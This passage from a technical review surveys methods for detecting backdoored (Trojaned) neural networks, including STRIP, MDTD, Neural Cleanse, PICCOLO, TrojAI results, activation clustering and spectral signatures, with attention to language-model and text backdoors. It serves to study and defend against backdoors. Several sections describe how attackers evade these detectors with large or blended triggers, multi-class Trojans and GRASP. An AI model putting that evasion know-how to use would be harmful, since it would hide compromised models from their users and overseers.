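The summary figures in the paper are better than those in its table. At a false positive rate of 3%, Gao and colleagues give an average miss rate of 1.1% for text and 3.55% for audio, but the table's rows average 1.9% and 4.5%. The text figure equals the mean of the best two of the three networks, and the audio figure is the result of one network. They also write that STRIP-ViTA always reaches 0% on vision tasks, but this leaves out the public network, which another team had Trojaned with a white square two pixels wide. That trigger worked 97.44% of the time, less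 often than the triggers in Gao and colleagues' own image networks.

Text is more sensitive than images to the choice of threshold. Lowering the false positive rate from 3% to 1% raises the miss rate on complaints from 3.5% to 19.6% for the LSTM but leaves it unchanged for the ResNet44 networks. This may be partly because replacing words can remove parts of the trigger itself. The trigger for film reviews consisted of seven words at fixed positions in a text of 100. If a program replaces 70 of the 100 words at random, about two trigger words survive on average, and all seven survive in only about one copy in 8,000. The test can succeed only because the network also reacts to parts of the trigger. A one-word trigger would disappear from 70% of the copies. When Gao and colleagues varied the trigger's length from one word to 15, longer triggers generally led to fewer misses, although the one-word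 attack was also weaker and worked only 69.86% of the time.

### MDTD: measuring the distance to the decision boundary

STRIP applies a disturbance of fixed strength and examines the network's predictions. MDTD, a detector for images, audio and graphs published by Rajabi and colleagues in 2023, searches for the smallest disturbance that changes the prediction. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one per class, and a decision boundary is where two regions meet. If a trigger makes the network predict the target class with very high confidence, triggered inputs should lie inside that class's region, far from any boundary.

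In the first stage, MDTD searches for a small change $\delta$ to the input $x$ that moves the output away from its label $y$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) + \lambda \lVert\delta\rVert$$

The first term rewards a larger loss, and the second keeps the change small. The search uses one of three methods for making adversarial examples:

- **FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method, computes once how the loss depends on each pixel and moves every pixel one step in the direction that increases the loss. It needs access to the weights.
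- **Iterative FGSM** takes many smaller steps and recomputes the direction each time, so it usually gives a better estimate.
- **HopSkipJump** needs only the network's outputs. It submits altered inputs and uses the answers to locate the boundary.

The second stage is a test for outliers. The user measures the distance $\delta$ (now a number) for a set of clean inputs, 500 in the image tests, and calculates their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. MDTD flags an input if

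$$|\delta-\mu| > \alpha\sigma, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{2}\,\operatorname{erfc}^{-1}(\gamma)$$

where $\gamma$ is the false positive rate that the user will tolerate and $\operatorname{erfc}$ is the complementary error function. The formula is just the usual rule for a normal distribution, in which a share $\gamma$ of all values lies more than $\alpha$ standard deviations from the mean. It gives $\alpha = 1.96$ for 5% and $\alpha = 1.44$ for 15%.

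Rajabi and colleagues write that a small $\alpha$ lowers the detection rate and a large one causes more false alarms. Under their rule the opposite is true, because a larger $\alpha$ moves the threshold outwards and fewer inputs exceed it. Their statement would be correct for $\gamma$, and elsewhere the paper also uses $\alpha$ for the tolerated false positive rate, so they seem to have confused the symbols. The rule also flags inputs that are unusually close to a boundary as well as those unusually far from it, so half of the tolerated false alarms fall on the side where the theory predicts no trigger.

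### What the distance measures

Before testing the detector, Rajabi and colleagues added random noise to 200 clean and 200 triggered images per trigger to estimate a related quantity, the certified radius. This is the radius of the largest ball around an input within which the network's answer stays the same. Applying the 5% rule to their averages shows how far apart clean and triggered inputs are. Only the upper threshold, $\mu + 1.96\sigma$, matters here, because the lower one is negative for all five datasets.

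| Dataset | Mean clean radius (standard deviation) | Upper threshold at 5% | Triggers whose mean radius exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 0.005 (0.045) | 0.093 | 6 of 6 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 0.015 (0.046) | 0.105 | 6 of 6 |
| Flower102, flowers | 0.038 (0.173) | 0.377 | 4 of 6 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 0.255 (0.268) | 0.780 | 4 of 6 |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 0.308 (0.326) | 0.947 | 0 of 6 |

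On CIFAR-10, images with a BadNets patch have a mean radius of 0.875, more than eight times the threshold. On GTSRB, the threshold is higher than the mean radius for every trigger, and higher even than 0.893, the largest mean for any dataset. The value 0.893 recurs with almost no spread, so it is probably the highest the estimate can return. If so, the rule could never flag a traffic sign. GTSRB images with the faint "L2" trigger have a mean radius of 0.239, which is lower than that of clean signs.

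Distance to a decision boundary measures how far an input must move before the network's answer changes. A trigger can make this distance large, but an easy, typical traffic sign can be just as far from a boundary. Distance is therefore useful for detecting triggers when clean inputs lie close to a boundary, as they do in the CIFAR networks, and stops being useful when many of them lie deep inside their own class. The type of image may not be the cause of this difference between datasets, because Rajabi and colleagues used a small four-layer network for GTSRB and SVHN and a larger design for the other three datasets.

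The normal distribution also describes these distances poorly. They can't be negative, yet on CIFAR-10 their standard deviation is three times their mean, so most clean images must lie near zero, with a few much farther away. The actual false positive rate may therefore differ from the one the user chose. In the audio tests, Rajabi and colleagues set a target of 15% and measured rates between 20.4% and 22.4%.

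The detector did better on traffic signs than expected from the radii. With iterative FGSM, it flagged 66% to 100% of triggered signs, depending on the trigger, and 9% to 19% of clean ones. Random noise mostly pushes an input in harmless directions, whereas FGSM pushes it in the direction that damages the answer most, so the two methods can rank the same inputs differently.

### MDTD's results

Rajabi and colleagues summarise each test with their own $F_1$-score, where TPR is the true positive rate and TNR is one minus the false positive rate:

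$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{TPR}\cdot \mathrm{TNR}}{\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{TNR}}$$

The table gives the lowest and highest score over six triggers.

| Dataset | MDTD, iterative FGSM | MDTD, HopSkipJump | Simplified STRIP | Frequency detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.80–0.98 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.88–0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.77–0.93 | 0.82–0.93 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.69–0.70 |
| GTSRB | 0.74–0.92 | 0.12–0.91 | 0.74–0.79 | 0.71–0.99 |
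| SVHN | 0.86–0.94 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.63–0.87 | 0.99 |
| Flower102 | 0.08–0.93 | 0.03–0.92 | 0.45–0.88 | 0 |

MDTD has the highest score in 20 of the 30 cases, even when the best of its three variants is picked each time, although Rajabi and colleagues write that it does so in almost all cases. The frequency detector, which looks for unusual frequencies in an image, has the highest score on all six SVHN triggers and three of the GTSRB ones. It had an advantage because it learned from the complete training set and from images altered with the trigger. On Flower102, it flagged every clean photograph, so it scored zero. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, which are meant for cleaning training data, never scored above 0.46.

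The comparison with STRIP is not quite fair either. Rajabi and colleagues blended each input with 20 clean images and flagged it if at least ten copies got the same label, instead of using entropy and a threshold fitted to each network. This version flagged 26% to 30% of clean CIFAR-10 images, while the original lets the user set that rate in advance. Some of MDTD's lead on CIFAR-10 probably comes from this simplification.

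MDTD's worst failure is the BadNets patch, a white square, on flowers. With iterative FGSM, it flagged clean photographs three times as often as triggered ones (13.2% against 4.4%). Rajabi and colleagues suggest that white flowers are hard to tell from the white square. But the trigger worked in 89.6% of cases, so the network evidently could tell them apart. The radii offer a more direct explanation. Both the patch and the L2 pattern have mean radii below the Flower102 threshold, which means that they change the network's answer without moving the input far past the boundary. With HopSkipJump, MDTD caught only 1.3% of flowers and 6.7% of traffic signs that carried the L2 pattern.

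The method also works on graphs, such as molecules or the call structure of a program. With iterative FGSM, it scored between 0.91 and 1.0 on four graph datasets. In the master's thesis *A Multi-Domain Trojan Detector for Deep Neural Networks*, Asokraj calls MDTD the first Trojan detector proposed for graphs, though Rajabi and colleagues cite one from 2022. MDTD scored about 0.8 on spoken commands.

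Rajabi and colleagues also trained networks to evade MDTD. On CIFAR-10, pushing clean images away from the decision boundary lowered MDTD's scores, but strong versions of the attack cut the network's accuracy to about 40% or less, which a buyer would notice. But on audio, the attack lowered the score for a trigger that replaces part of the recording from 0.80 to 0.69 while accuracy stayed above 94%. In another test, they gave half of the triggered training images their correct labels. MDTD's score for the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 dropped to 0.16, and the trigger still worked 71% of the time.

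### Input-level tests of 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended this idea from classifiers to object detectors. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), these tests add noise or overlays to an image and check whether the detected boxes and their scores change. Boxes that a trigger produces tend to persist.

*Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), a detector for diffusion models, flags instability, whereas STRIP flags stability. Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise in many steps, and at each step the network predicts the noise that remains. The detector compares the predictions at neighbouring steps. They stay consistent for clean prompts but jump for triggered ones, because a triggered prompt has to pull the image off its normal course at some stage. Applying STRIP's rule to this signal would therefore flag the wrong prompts.

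For language models, the main objection to perturbing inputs is now the expense. *STAR* (2026) deals with backdoors that an attacker plants in the prompt. Weight analysis cannot detect these backdoors because they leave the weights unchanged, so inputs and outputs are the natural place to look. But the paper argues that repeatedly querying a model with perturbed prompts is too slow and expensive for a live service.

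Perturbation tests have done badly on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute at every layer how much attention each patch should get. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on four attacks designed for such networks. TeCo degrades the image, for instance by blurring it, and checks whether the labels stay consistent. Scale-Up multiplies the pixel values, and PatchProc manipulates single patches. BackdoorIDS, an earlier method by the same team, hides more and more of the image and tracks its embedding, the list of numbers with which the network represents it. DetectViT reads the attention values directly, without perturbing the image.

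| Detector | BadViT | TrojViT | BadCLIP | BadVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 78.0% / 61.9% | 55.0% / 51.8% | 99.2% / 39.5% | not applicable |
| Scale-Up | 88.7% / 30.7% | 85.0% / 42.0% | 91.8% / 65.0% | not applicable |
| PatchProc | 90.6% / 18.4% | 87.6% / 21.4% | 87.0% / 26.8% | not applicable |
| BackdoorIDS | 80.8% / 9.7% | 5.0% / 10.8% | 93.2% / 16.9% | 96.0% / 16.0% |
| DetectViT | 100% / 1.6% | 90.8% / 5.9% | 100% / 0.2% | 96.0% / 3.0% |

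Each cell gives the true positive rate and then the false positive rate. The three label-based tests flagged between 18% and 65% of clean images. In these experiments 5% of the images contained a trigger, so even in PatchProc's best result, against BadViT, only about one alarm in five was correct. TeCo also took up to 4.3 seconds per image, compared with about 0.01 seconds for DetectViT. Huang and colleagues ran this comparison to promote their own method, so the rivals' results need independent confirmation. But PatchProc was designed for vision transformers, so an unfamiliar type of network can't explain its false alarms.

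Methods that don't perturb the input also have trouble setting a threshold. DetectViT computes two scores and sets each threshold three standard deviations above the mean score of some presumably clean images, which should give a false positive rate below 0.15% per score. When calibrated on 64 photographs of food, it flagged 20.3% of the clean images in the TrojViT test. STRIP and MDTD also set their thresholds from clean examples, so calibrating them on the wrong kind of image might produce more false positives too. *TED++* (2025), which follows an input through the network's layers, requires as few as two clean examples per class, but they have to come from the network's own task.

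BackdoorIDS and PatchProc also fail on different attacks in the table, which matters for anyone who wants to combine evidence. TrojViT's attacker changes only the final part of the network, which turns embeddings into labels. The embeddings look normal, and BackdoorIDS catches 5% of the triggered images, but the effect shows up in the labels, where PatchProc catches 87.6%. BadVision attacks a model that describes images in free text, so PatchProc has no labels to use and can't run, while BackdoorIDS catches 96%. Running both would give some cover against each attack but would also create two sources of false alarms. If an alarm from either were enough, between 21% and 32% of the clean images in the TrojViT test would be flagged, depending on how much the two sets of false alarms overlap.

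## Evidence from reconstructing the trigger

STRIP and MDTD need an input that contains the trigger. Someone judging a network before installing it can try trigger inversion instead. If a sticker makes the network classify almost any stop sign as a speed-limit sign, a program with access to the network can search for an image change that has the same effect. Some change will fool a clean network too, so the detector also has to check whether the change it found is suspiciously small.

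### Neural Cleanse

Many later methods build on the search that Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Neural Cleanse*. It describes a trigger by a pattern $\Delta$, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The mask sets how much of the original pixel the pattern replaces:

$$A(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For each class $c$, the search then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

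$$\sum_{x}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(A(x)),\,c\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

over a set of clean images. The first term falls as more of the images end up in class $c$. The second is the sum of all mask values, so it penalises large triggers. A sticker that completely covers 4 × 4 pixels has a mask size of 16. The program adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes so that the trigger sends more than 99% of the clean images to class $c$.

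Reconstructing a trigger for each class gives one mask size per class. In a clean network, getting every image classified as the same class takes a large change to the images, whichever class it is. A Trojan creates a shortcut into the target class, so the mask for that class should be much smaller than the rest.

Suppose that the masks for a ten-class network have sizes 20, 92, 96, 98, 100, 100, 102, 104, 105 and 108. The median is 100. The distances from it are 80, 8, 4, 2, 0, 0, 2, 4, 5 and 8, and their median is 4. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed, and gets about 5.93. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by 5.93. The first class scores $80/5.93 \approx 13.5$, far above the cut-off of 2, and the class with a mask size of 92 scores only 1.3. Neural Cleanse doesn't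 flag unusually large masks. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the first class would have scored only about 3, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

The cut-off is loose enough to flag innocent classes by chance. About 2.3% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations below the mean, so if mask sizes were normally distributed, roughly one in five clean ten-class networks would have at least one flagged class. A clean network with 1,283 classes would have about 29 flagged classes. Wang and colleagues tested a face-recognition network of that size, and Neural Cleanse flagged 23 innocent classes in the Trojaned version but none in the clean one. Real mask sizes evidently don't follow a normal distribution closely, so a user would do better to base the cut-off on clean networks.

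Neural Cleanse correctly classified all the networks in the main test. The six Trojaned networks, which recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, all scored above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. In the four networks with a BadNets-style white square, the reconstructed trigger was in the right place but usually a little smaller than the original. In the other two, the attackers had tuned the triggers to excite particular internal units, and the reconstructed triggers were in the wrong place and much smaller than the real ones, with a mask size of 311 instead of 3,481 in one case. The search finds a small change that activates the Trojan, and this change may look nothing like the attacker's trigger.

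### Where the small-mask assumption breaks

The simplest way to defeat the outlier test is to use a large trigger. On 32 × 32 pixel traffic signs, Neural Cleanse stopped detecting white squares once they were larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. A trigger blended into the image can be hard to see and still have a large mask. If the attacker mixes a second picture into the whole sign at a strength of 10%, the mask size is $0.1 \times 1{,}024 \approx 102$, which would be an ordinary value in the ten-class example.

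Filters don't fit the formula. A sepia filter calculates each new colour from the old one, whereas $\Delta$ adds the same colours to every image. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that such searches fail on style changes because they assume a static pattern.

A trigger that only works on one source class doesn't meet the requirement that the trigger work on 99% of clean images. If a sticker only affects stop signs, the search has to find another way to change how the network classifies all the other signs, which makes the mask larger. Wang and colleagues address this by running a separate search for every pair of source and target classes. This worked on a digit-recognition network with a trigger for one such pair, but a network with 43 classes would need 1,806 searches.

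An attacker can also defeat the outlier test by planting Trojans in several classes. If five of ten classes are Trojaned and have masks of size 20, and the other five have masks of size 100, the median is 60, every class is 40 away from it, and every anomaly index is 0.67. In practice the test fails with a smaller share of Trojaned classes, at more than eight out of 43 for traffic signs. The search still reconstructed every trigger, so someone looking at the masks could have spotted the Trojans that the outlier test missed.

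The search can go wrong even on small patches. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse can miss the attacks it was designed to detect by getting stuck in a local minimum, a solution that no small adjustment improves. It can also find an almost perfect trigger for a class that nobody poisoned.

### Better searches for images

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, tested Neural Cleanse on the public networks from TrojAI's first four rounds, where its ROC-AUC was between 0.50 and 0.63. Their own method, TopoTrigger, changes the search for a trigger in two ways.

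First, TopoTrigger searches for any change that makes the network change its answer, rather than searching for a trigger for each class. It repeats the search three times, with a diversity loss that favors candidates that differ from earlier ones, because the first might lead to the wrong class.

Second, a topological loss pushes the mask to form one connected piece. Imagine the mask as a landscape whose height at each pixel is the mask value, covered by water that slowly drains away. Each peak emerges as an island and later joins a neighbouring island when the water drops below the saddle between them. The loss adds up the squared height difference between emergence and merging for every island except the most prominent:

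$$\mathcal{L}_{topo} = \sum_{i \neq i^*} (b_i - d_i)^2$$

Here $b_i$ is the water level at which island $i$ emerges, $d_i$ is the level at which it merges, and $i^*$ is the most prominent island. A second peak of height 0.7, joined to the main one by a saddle at 0.2, adds $0.5^2 = 0.25$. Gradient descent lowers the peak and raises the saddle until the second island disappears or merges with the first. Unlike a plain limit on size, this allows a trigger of any shape.

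Finally, a small neural network classifies the suspect network using features such as each candidate's size, its number of pieces and how well it changes the answer. This classifier has to learn from labelled networks.

| Public TrojAI networks | TopoTrigger | Neural Cleanse | Best of five earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, Jun 2020 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Round 2, Aug 2020 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
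| Round 3, Dec 2020 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Round 4, Feb 2021 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The values are ROC-AUCs. TopoTrigger's come from cross-validation, so it was trained on most of the networks in a round and scored on the others. The two new losses explain only part of its lead. In round 4, its ROC-AUC was still 0.89 without the topological loss and 0.85 with a single candidate and no diversity loss. Much of the remaining lead probably comes from the trained classifier, since Neural Cleanse uses no labelled networks. With 25 training networks instead of 800, TopoTrigger's ROC-AUC dropped to 0.77.

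To reconstruct filter triggers, the TrojAI teams changed the search space. Reese and colleagues describe UNICORN, which learns to transform pixels into another representation, such as frequencies, and looks for the mask and pattern there. Wang, Mei and colleagues proposed FeatureRE, which also constrains the network's internal features, so it already combines two kinds of evidence.

### Searching for words

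Image methods can't be applied directly to text because words can't change by small amounts, according to *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (2022).

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *PICCOLO*, get around the problem by replacing the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. They also rewrite the step that splits text into tokens as a series of matrix multiplications, so that gradients can pass through it. The search then has three steps:

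1. It inserts the unknown word into a set of clean sentences.
2. It adjusts the probabilities until the network misclassifies the sentences. Words that end up with high probabilities are likely parts of the trigger.
3. It tests whether the network is unusually sensitive to the presence of any of these words.

The last step is necessary because the reconstructed words often fail to activate the Trojan alone. PICCOLO is not designed to recover the exact phrase, which is hard to do when its length is unknown. Reese and colleagues report an ROC-AUC of around 0.9 for PICCOLO on 3,839 networks from three TrojAI text rounds and two other attacks. PICCOLO also earned its team first place in the April and May 2021 rounds.

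Mixtures of words create a new problem. A search may settle on a blend of hundreds of words that fools the network but matches no text anyone could type. DBS, the method in *Constrained Optimization*, controls this with a temperature $T$. If $z_i$ is the search's current score for word $i$, its share of the mixture is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two words score 2 and 1, the first gets 73% of the mixture at $T = 1$ and 99.995% at $T = 0.1$. Starting at a low temperature would trap the search at the first word that works moderately well, so DBS lowers the temperature gradually.

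The vocabulary also limits what a search can find. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which tests newer inversion methods on text classification, couldn't evaluate PICCOLO on the trigger "mb" because PICCOLO's word list didn't include it. Some of the other older methods found "mb" in only some networks. Their results trailed those of the paper's own method most on the three-word trigger "Tell me seriously".

### Searching around objects

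An object detector draws many boxes on an image and labels each one, so the search has to cover which object the trigger affects, where the trigger goes and which box should change, as well as the target class. In the August 2022 round, a Trojan detector had ten minutes per network, but according to Reese and colleagues, existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse needed 50 hours on average.

ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds. It first selects a few suspicious-looking pairs of source and target classes, then places a candidate trigger near an object and tries for a few steps to change all the boxes at once. It then concentrates on the boxes where confidence in the target class has risen most. It also restricts the trigger to polygons, because most attacks on object detectors use patches that someone could attach to a real object.

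The restriction matters because attackers can train an object detector to respond only to the exact patch. ODSCAN's reconstructions then often work on only 50% to 70% of images, while optimised patches can fool clean detectors more than half the time. Because these success rates overlap, ODSCAN also uses the network's confidence in each box. On 594 networks from two rounds, it was 94% accurate, compared with 61% for adapted image scanners.

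### Results in the TrojAI rounds

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the networks grew. The table shows the ROC-AUCs they list for the three teams that used it on images and text.

| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2020, traffic signs | 0.91 | – | – |
| Aug 2020, traffic signs | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
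| Dec 2020, traffic signs | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Feb 2021, traffic signs | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Mar 2021, sentiment | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| Apr 2021, sentiment | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| May 2021, named entities | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| Sep 2021, question answering | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Jan 2022, mixed text tasks | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Aug 2022, object detection | 0.96 | – | – |
| Sep 2022, image classification | – | – | 0.86 |
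| Feb 2023, object detection | 0.93 | – | – |

The Purdue team's results best support this judgement. Its ROC-AUC stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 across very different tasks. The score didn't fall in April 2021, when the teams got far fewer public sentiment networks than in March, whereas the Indiana team's dropped from 0.95 to 0.79. But inversion doesn't guarantee well-calibrated probabilities. In August 2020, the Indiana team's cross-entropy loss was 6.19, nine times the loss from always answering 0.5.

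Reese and colleagues' full list covers 17 rounds, but they chose rounds in which the methods had reached acceptable scores. Some of the later entries are also not clearly inversion. For example, SRI has an ROC-AUC of 1.00 in two reinforcement-learning rounds, but the method described for those rounds measures how sensitive a network's decisions are to its inputs, without reconstructing a trigger. The case for inversion is therefore strongest for images, text classification and object detection.

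Inversion also produces a trigger, such as a sticker, that the user can test on new photographs, whereas a suspicious weight statistic gives only a score. But inverting a clean network can also produce a convincing trigger. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) found in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* that existing scanners could raise hundreds of false alarms on networks from rounds 2 to 4.

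### What a search costs

Inversion has to solve a new optimisation problem for every network, and usually for every class, whereas a trained weight classifier can classify a new network almost immediately. For the face network with 1,283 classes, Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours for all of them. Larger networks with 2,622 classes could take up to 17 days. Testing every pair of classes would multiply the time by roughly the number of classes, from 5.2 hours to about nine months. Wang and colleagues suggest a divide-and-conquer search that would need much less computation, but leave its evaluation to future work.

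Much of this effort goes into classes that are obviously not Trojaned. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of mask sizes settled after about ten rounds of optimisation, so they stopped there for most classes and completed the search only for the 100 most suspicious and 100 random ones. This took 1.3 hours and still found the Trojaned class.

K-Arm, a method from the Purdue team, repeatedly selects which class to work on next. It favours classes whose masks are small or shrinking quickly, but sometimes picks others at random. In one TrojAI network, the target class had a larger mask than many others until the fifth round, so keeping only the classes with the smallest masks after the first round might have discarded it. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with earlier methods.

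### What makes a Trojan hard to find

The Indiana team analysed detectability mathematically. It compared the distribution of inputs and outputs in the network's normal task with the distribution that the Trojaned network has in effect learned. The distance $d$ between them is the total probability that the second distribution adds to triggered cases. The closer the two are, the harder the Trojan should be to detect. When triggered inputs are more common in the second distribution than in the first, the distance satisfies

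$$\Big(\frac{\beta}{Z}-\frac{1-\eta}{\kappa}\Big)P(B)\;\le\; d\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{Z}\,P(B)$$

where $Z$ is a normalising constant. The other terms describe what the attacker can change:

- **$P(B)$** is the probability of an input on which the trigger would work. It is small for source-class-specific triggers and for Trojans that ignore slightly altered versions of the trigger.
- **$\kappa$** measures how much rarer triggered inputs are in ordinary data than the same inputs without the trigger. A trigger that looks like normal data has a low $\kappa$, which lowers the minimum distance.
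- **$\beta$** measures how heavily the Trojaned network weights the triggered inputs. It rises if the Trojan also changes answers to inputs without a trigger.
- **$\eta$** measures how much the outputs change. A small change in the answer can be harder to detect than a completely different one.

If a trigger works on 90% of inputs, almost never occurs naturally and completely changes the output, and $\beta$ is 0.1, then $Z$ is about 1.09 and the distance is about 0.083. If the attacker restricts the trigger to a tenth of those inputs and $\beta$ stays the same, the distance falls to about 0.009. The distance doesn't measure how well a particular search works, so this drop doesn't imply that a detector's error rate rises ninefold.

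If stickers similar to the trigger also work a little, gradient descent can improve a poor guess step by step. This helps explain why attackers train networks to respond only to an exact trigger. The Indiana team developed an attack, GRASP, that changes how the network responds around triggered inputs. It evaded gradient-based inversion without weakening the Trojan.

### Inversion in 2025 and 2026

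Recent work has moved beyond the small mask, partly because the networks have changed. CLIP, for instance, is a family of networks that classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) examines CLIP networks that someone else has adapted to a new task, using unlabelled images unrelated to that task. For each class $c$, it searches for one change $\delta$ that makes class $c$ beat its strongest competitor on as many of these images as possible:

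$$\max_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\neq c} l_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le \frac{4}{255}$$

Here $D$ is the set of images and $l_c$ is the similarity between an image and the description of class $c$. The change can affect every pixel, but each by at most 4 of the 255 brightness steps. This limit suits faint triggers spread over the whole image. A white sticker on a dark sign changes many pixels by far more, so the method can't reproduce it, although it may find a different change that moves images into the same class.

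*InverTune* (2025) keeps the mask and pattern but optimises them using CLIP's embeddings. The paper claims that this method can also reconstruct triggers that transform the whole image, usually within a few hundred steps. However, a single pattern can only approximate a colour filter, because the right colours differ between images.

It is now less clear how closely a reconstructed trigger must match the real one. Earlier work often aimed only to find the target class, since even an inaccurate trigger could help repair the network. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) argues that this no longer works well when attackers hide the trigger among features of the source images, because an imprecise search may recover those features instead. It also finds that larger networks, higher resolutions and triggers that cover the whole image make detection harder.

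*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, reports that composite triggers, which need several parts at once, remain difficult to reconstruct. The TrojAI programme made progress on one type, a Trojan that activates only when an image and the accompanying question both contain a trigger. The SRI team's TIJO searches for both parts together, and Reese and colleagues report that it raised the ROC-AUC on such networks from 0.6 to 0.92. For defenders who can only query a network, the survey cites DeBackdoor, which had almost perfect accuracy in tests with several attacks and network designs. But the survey describes attacks built to evade trigger reconstruction, so failing to find a trigger is only weak evidence that a network is clean.

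## Evidence from activations

Trigger inversion can miss a Trojan if the trigger is not the kind of pattern it searches for. Activations may still reveal the Trojan, whatever the trigger looks like. Suppose a traffic-sign network labels a stop sign with a sticker on it "speed limit". Real speed-limit signs get the same label through different units, which respond to their shape and number. The stickered sign activates units that respond to stop signs and others that respond to the sticker.

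### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, used this difference to find poisoned examples in a training set:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Group the examples by label and compress each example's activations to ten numbers.
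4. Split each group into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres so that the examples lie as close as possible to the nearer one.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data. Chen and colleagues tried three tests. One compares the sizes of the clusters, since poisoned examples should form the smaller one. Another computes a silhouette score, which is high when the clusters are compact and far apart. The third removes a cluster, retrains the network and has it classify the removed examples. The retrained network classifies most stickered stop signs as stop signs, but still classifies real speed-limit signs as speed-limit signs. This test was the most reliable, but it requires training a second network.

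On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels gave only 58.6%. The method made no errors on traffic signs or film reviews. It also reached 99.9% after Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with three other digits, so natural variety within a class did not prevent detection.

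The two tests that need less computation are less convincing. Some clean digit classes divided 70 to 30, almost the same split as a class of warning signs that was about 30% poisoned. The silhouette score for the warning signs was 0.09 with or without the poison, although Chen and colleagues write that poisoned classes consistently scored higher than the same classes without poison.

### Spectral signatures

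Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which the activations of a class vary most. Let $R(x_i)$ be the list of activations for example $i$ and $\hat{R}$ the average over all examples with the same label. The differences $R(x_i)-\hat{R}$ form the rows of a matrix, and its top right singular vector $v$ is the direction of greatest variation. Each example's outlier score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

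$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat{R})\cdot v\big)^2$$

The method removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network.

Suppose a layer has only two units, one for the brightness of the image and one for the sticker. Ten images are labeled "speed limit". Eight are clean, four with activations (4, 0) and four with (6, 0). The other two are stickered stop signs, with activations (4, 10) and (6, 10). The average activation is (5, 2). The squared differences from this average add up to 10 for brightness and 160 for the sticker, so $v$ points along the sticker unit. Every clean image scores $(0-2)^2 = 4$ and both stickered ones score $(10-2)^2 = 64$. Clustering would also separate the two groups.

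An equally strong sticker can go undetected when natural variation is larger. If brightness varies between 0 and 10 instead of between 4 and 6, its squared differences add up to 250, so $v$ points along the brightness unit and all ten images score 25. K-means also fails, because it now separates dark images from bright ones.

Tran and colleagues derive a condition under which the scores are guaranteed to work. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is poisoned and neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, it is enough that the group averages $\mu$ satisfy

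$$\lVert \mu_{clean}-\mu_{poisoned}\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Some threshold then misclassifies less than a share $\varepsilon$ of each group. For this guarantee, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart with 5% poison and about 24 with 1%. The method can work with smaller gaps, but rare poison is harder to find.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. Their triggers were single pixels or small shapes. In most tests the method removed all but a few poisoned images. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining still cut the trigger's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Stronger Trojans were easier to remove, and at most five poisoned images remained when the trigger had worked more than 95% of the time.

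However, the method doesn't determine whether anyone poisoned the data, so it can't show whether a network is Trojaned. The user sets an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the method removes 1.5 times that many from every class. With a limit of 250, it would discard 3,750 CIFAR-10 images even if all of them were clean. The removals hardly affected accuracy, so the method is acceptable for cleaning data.

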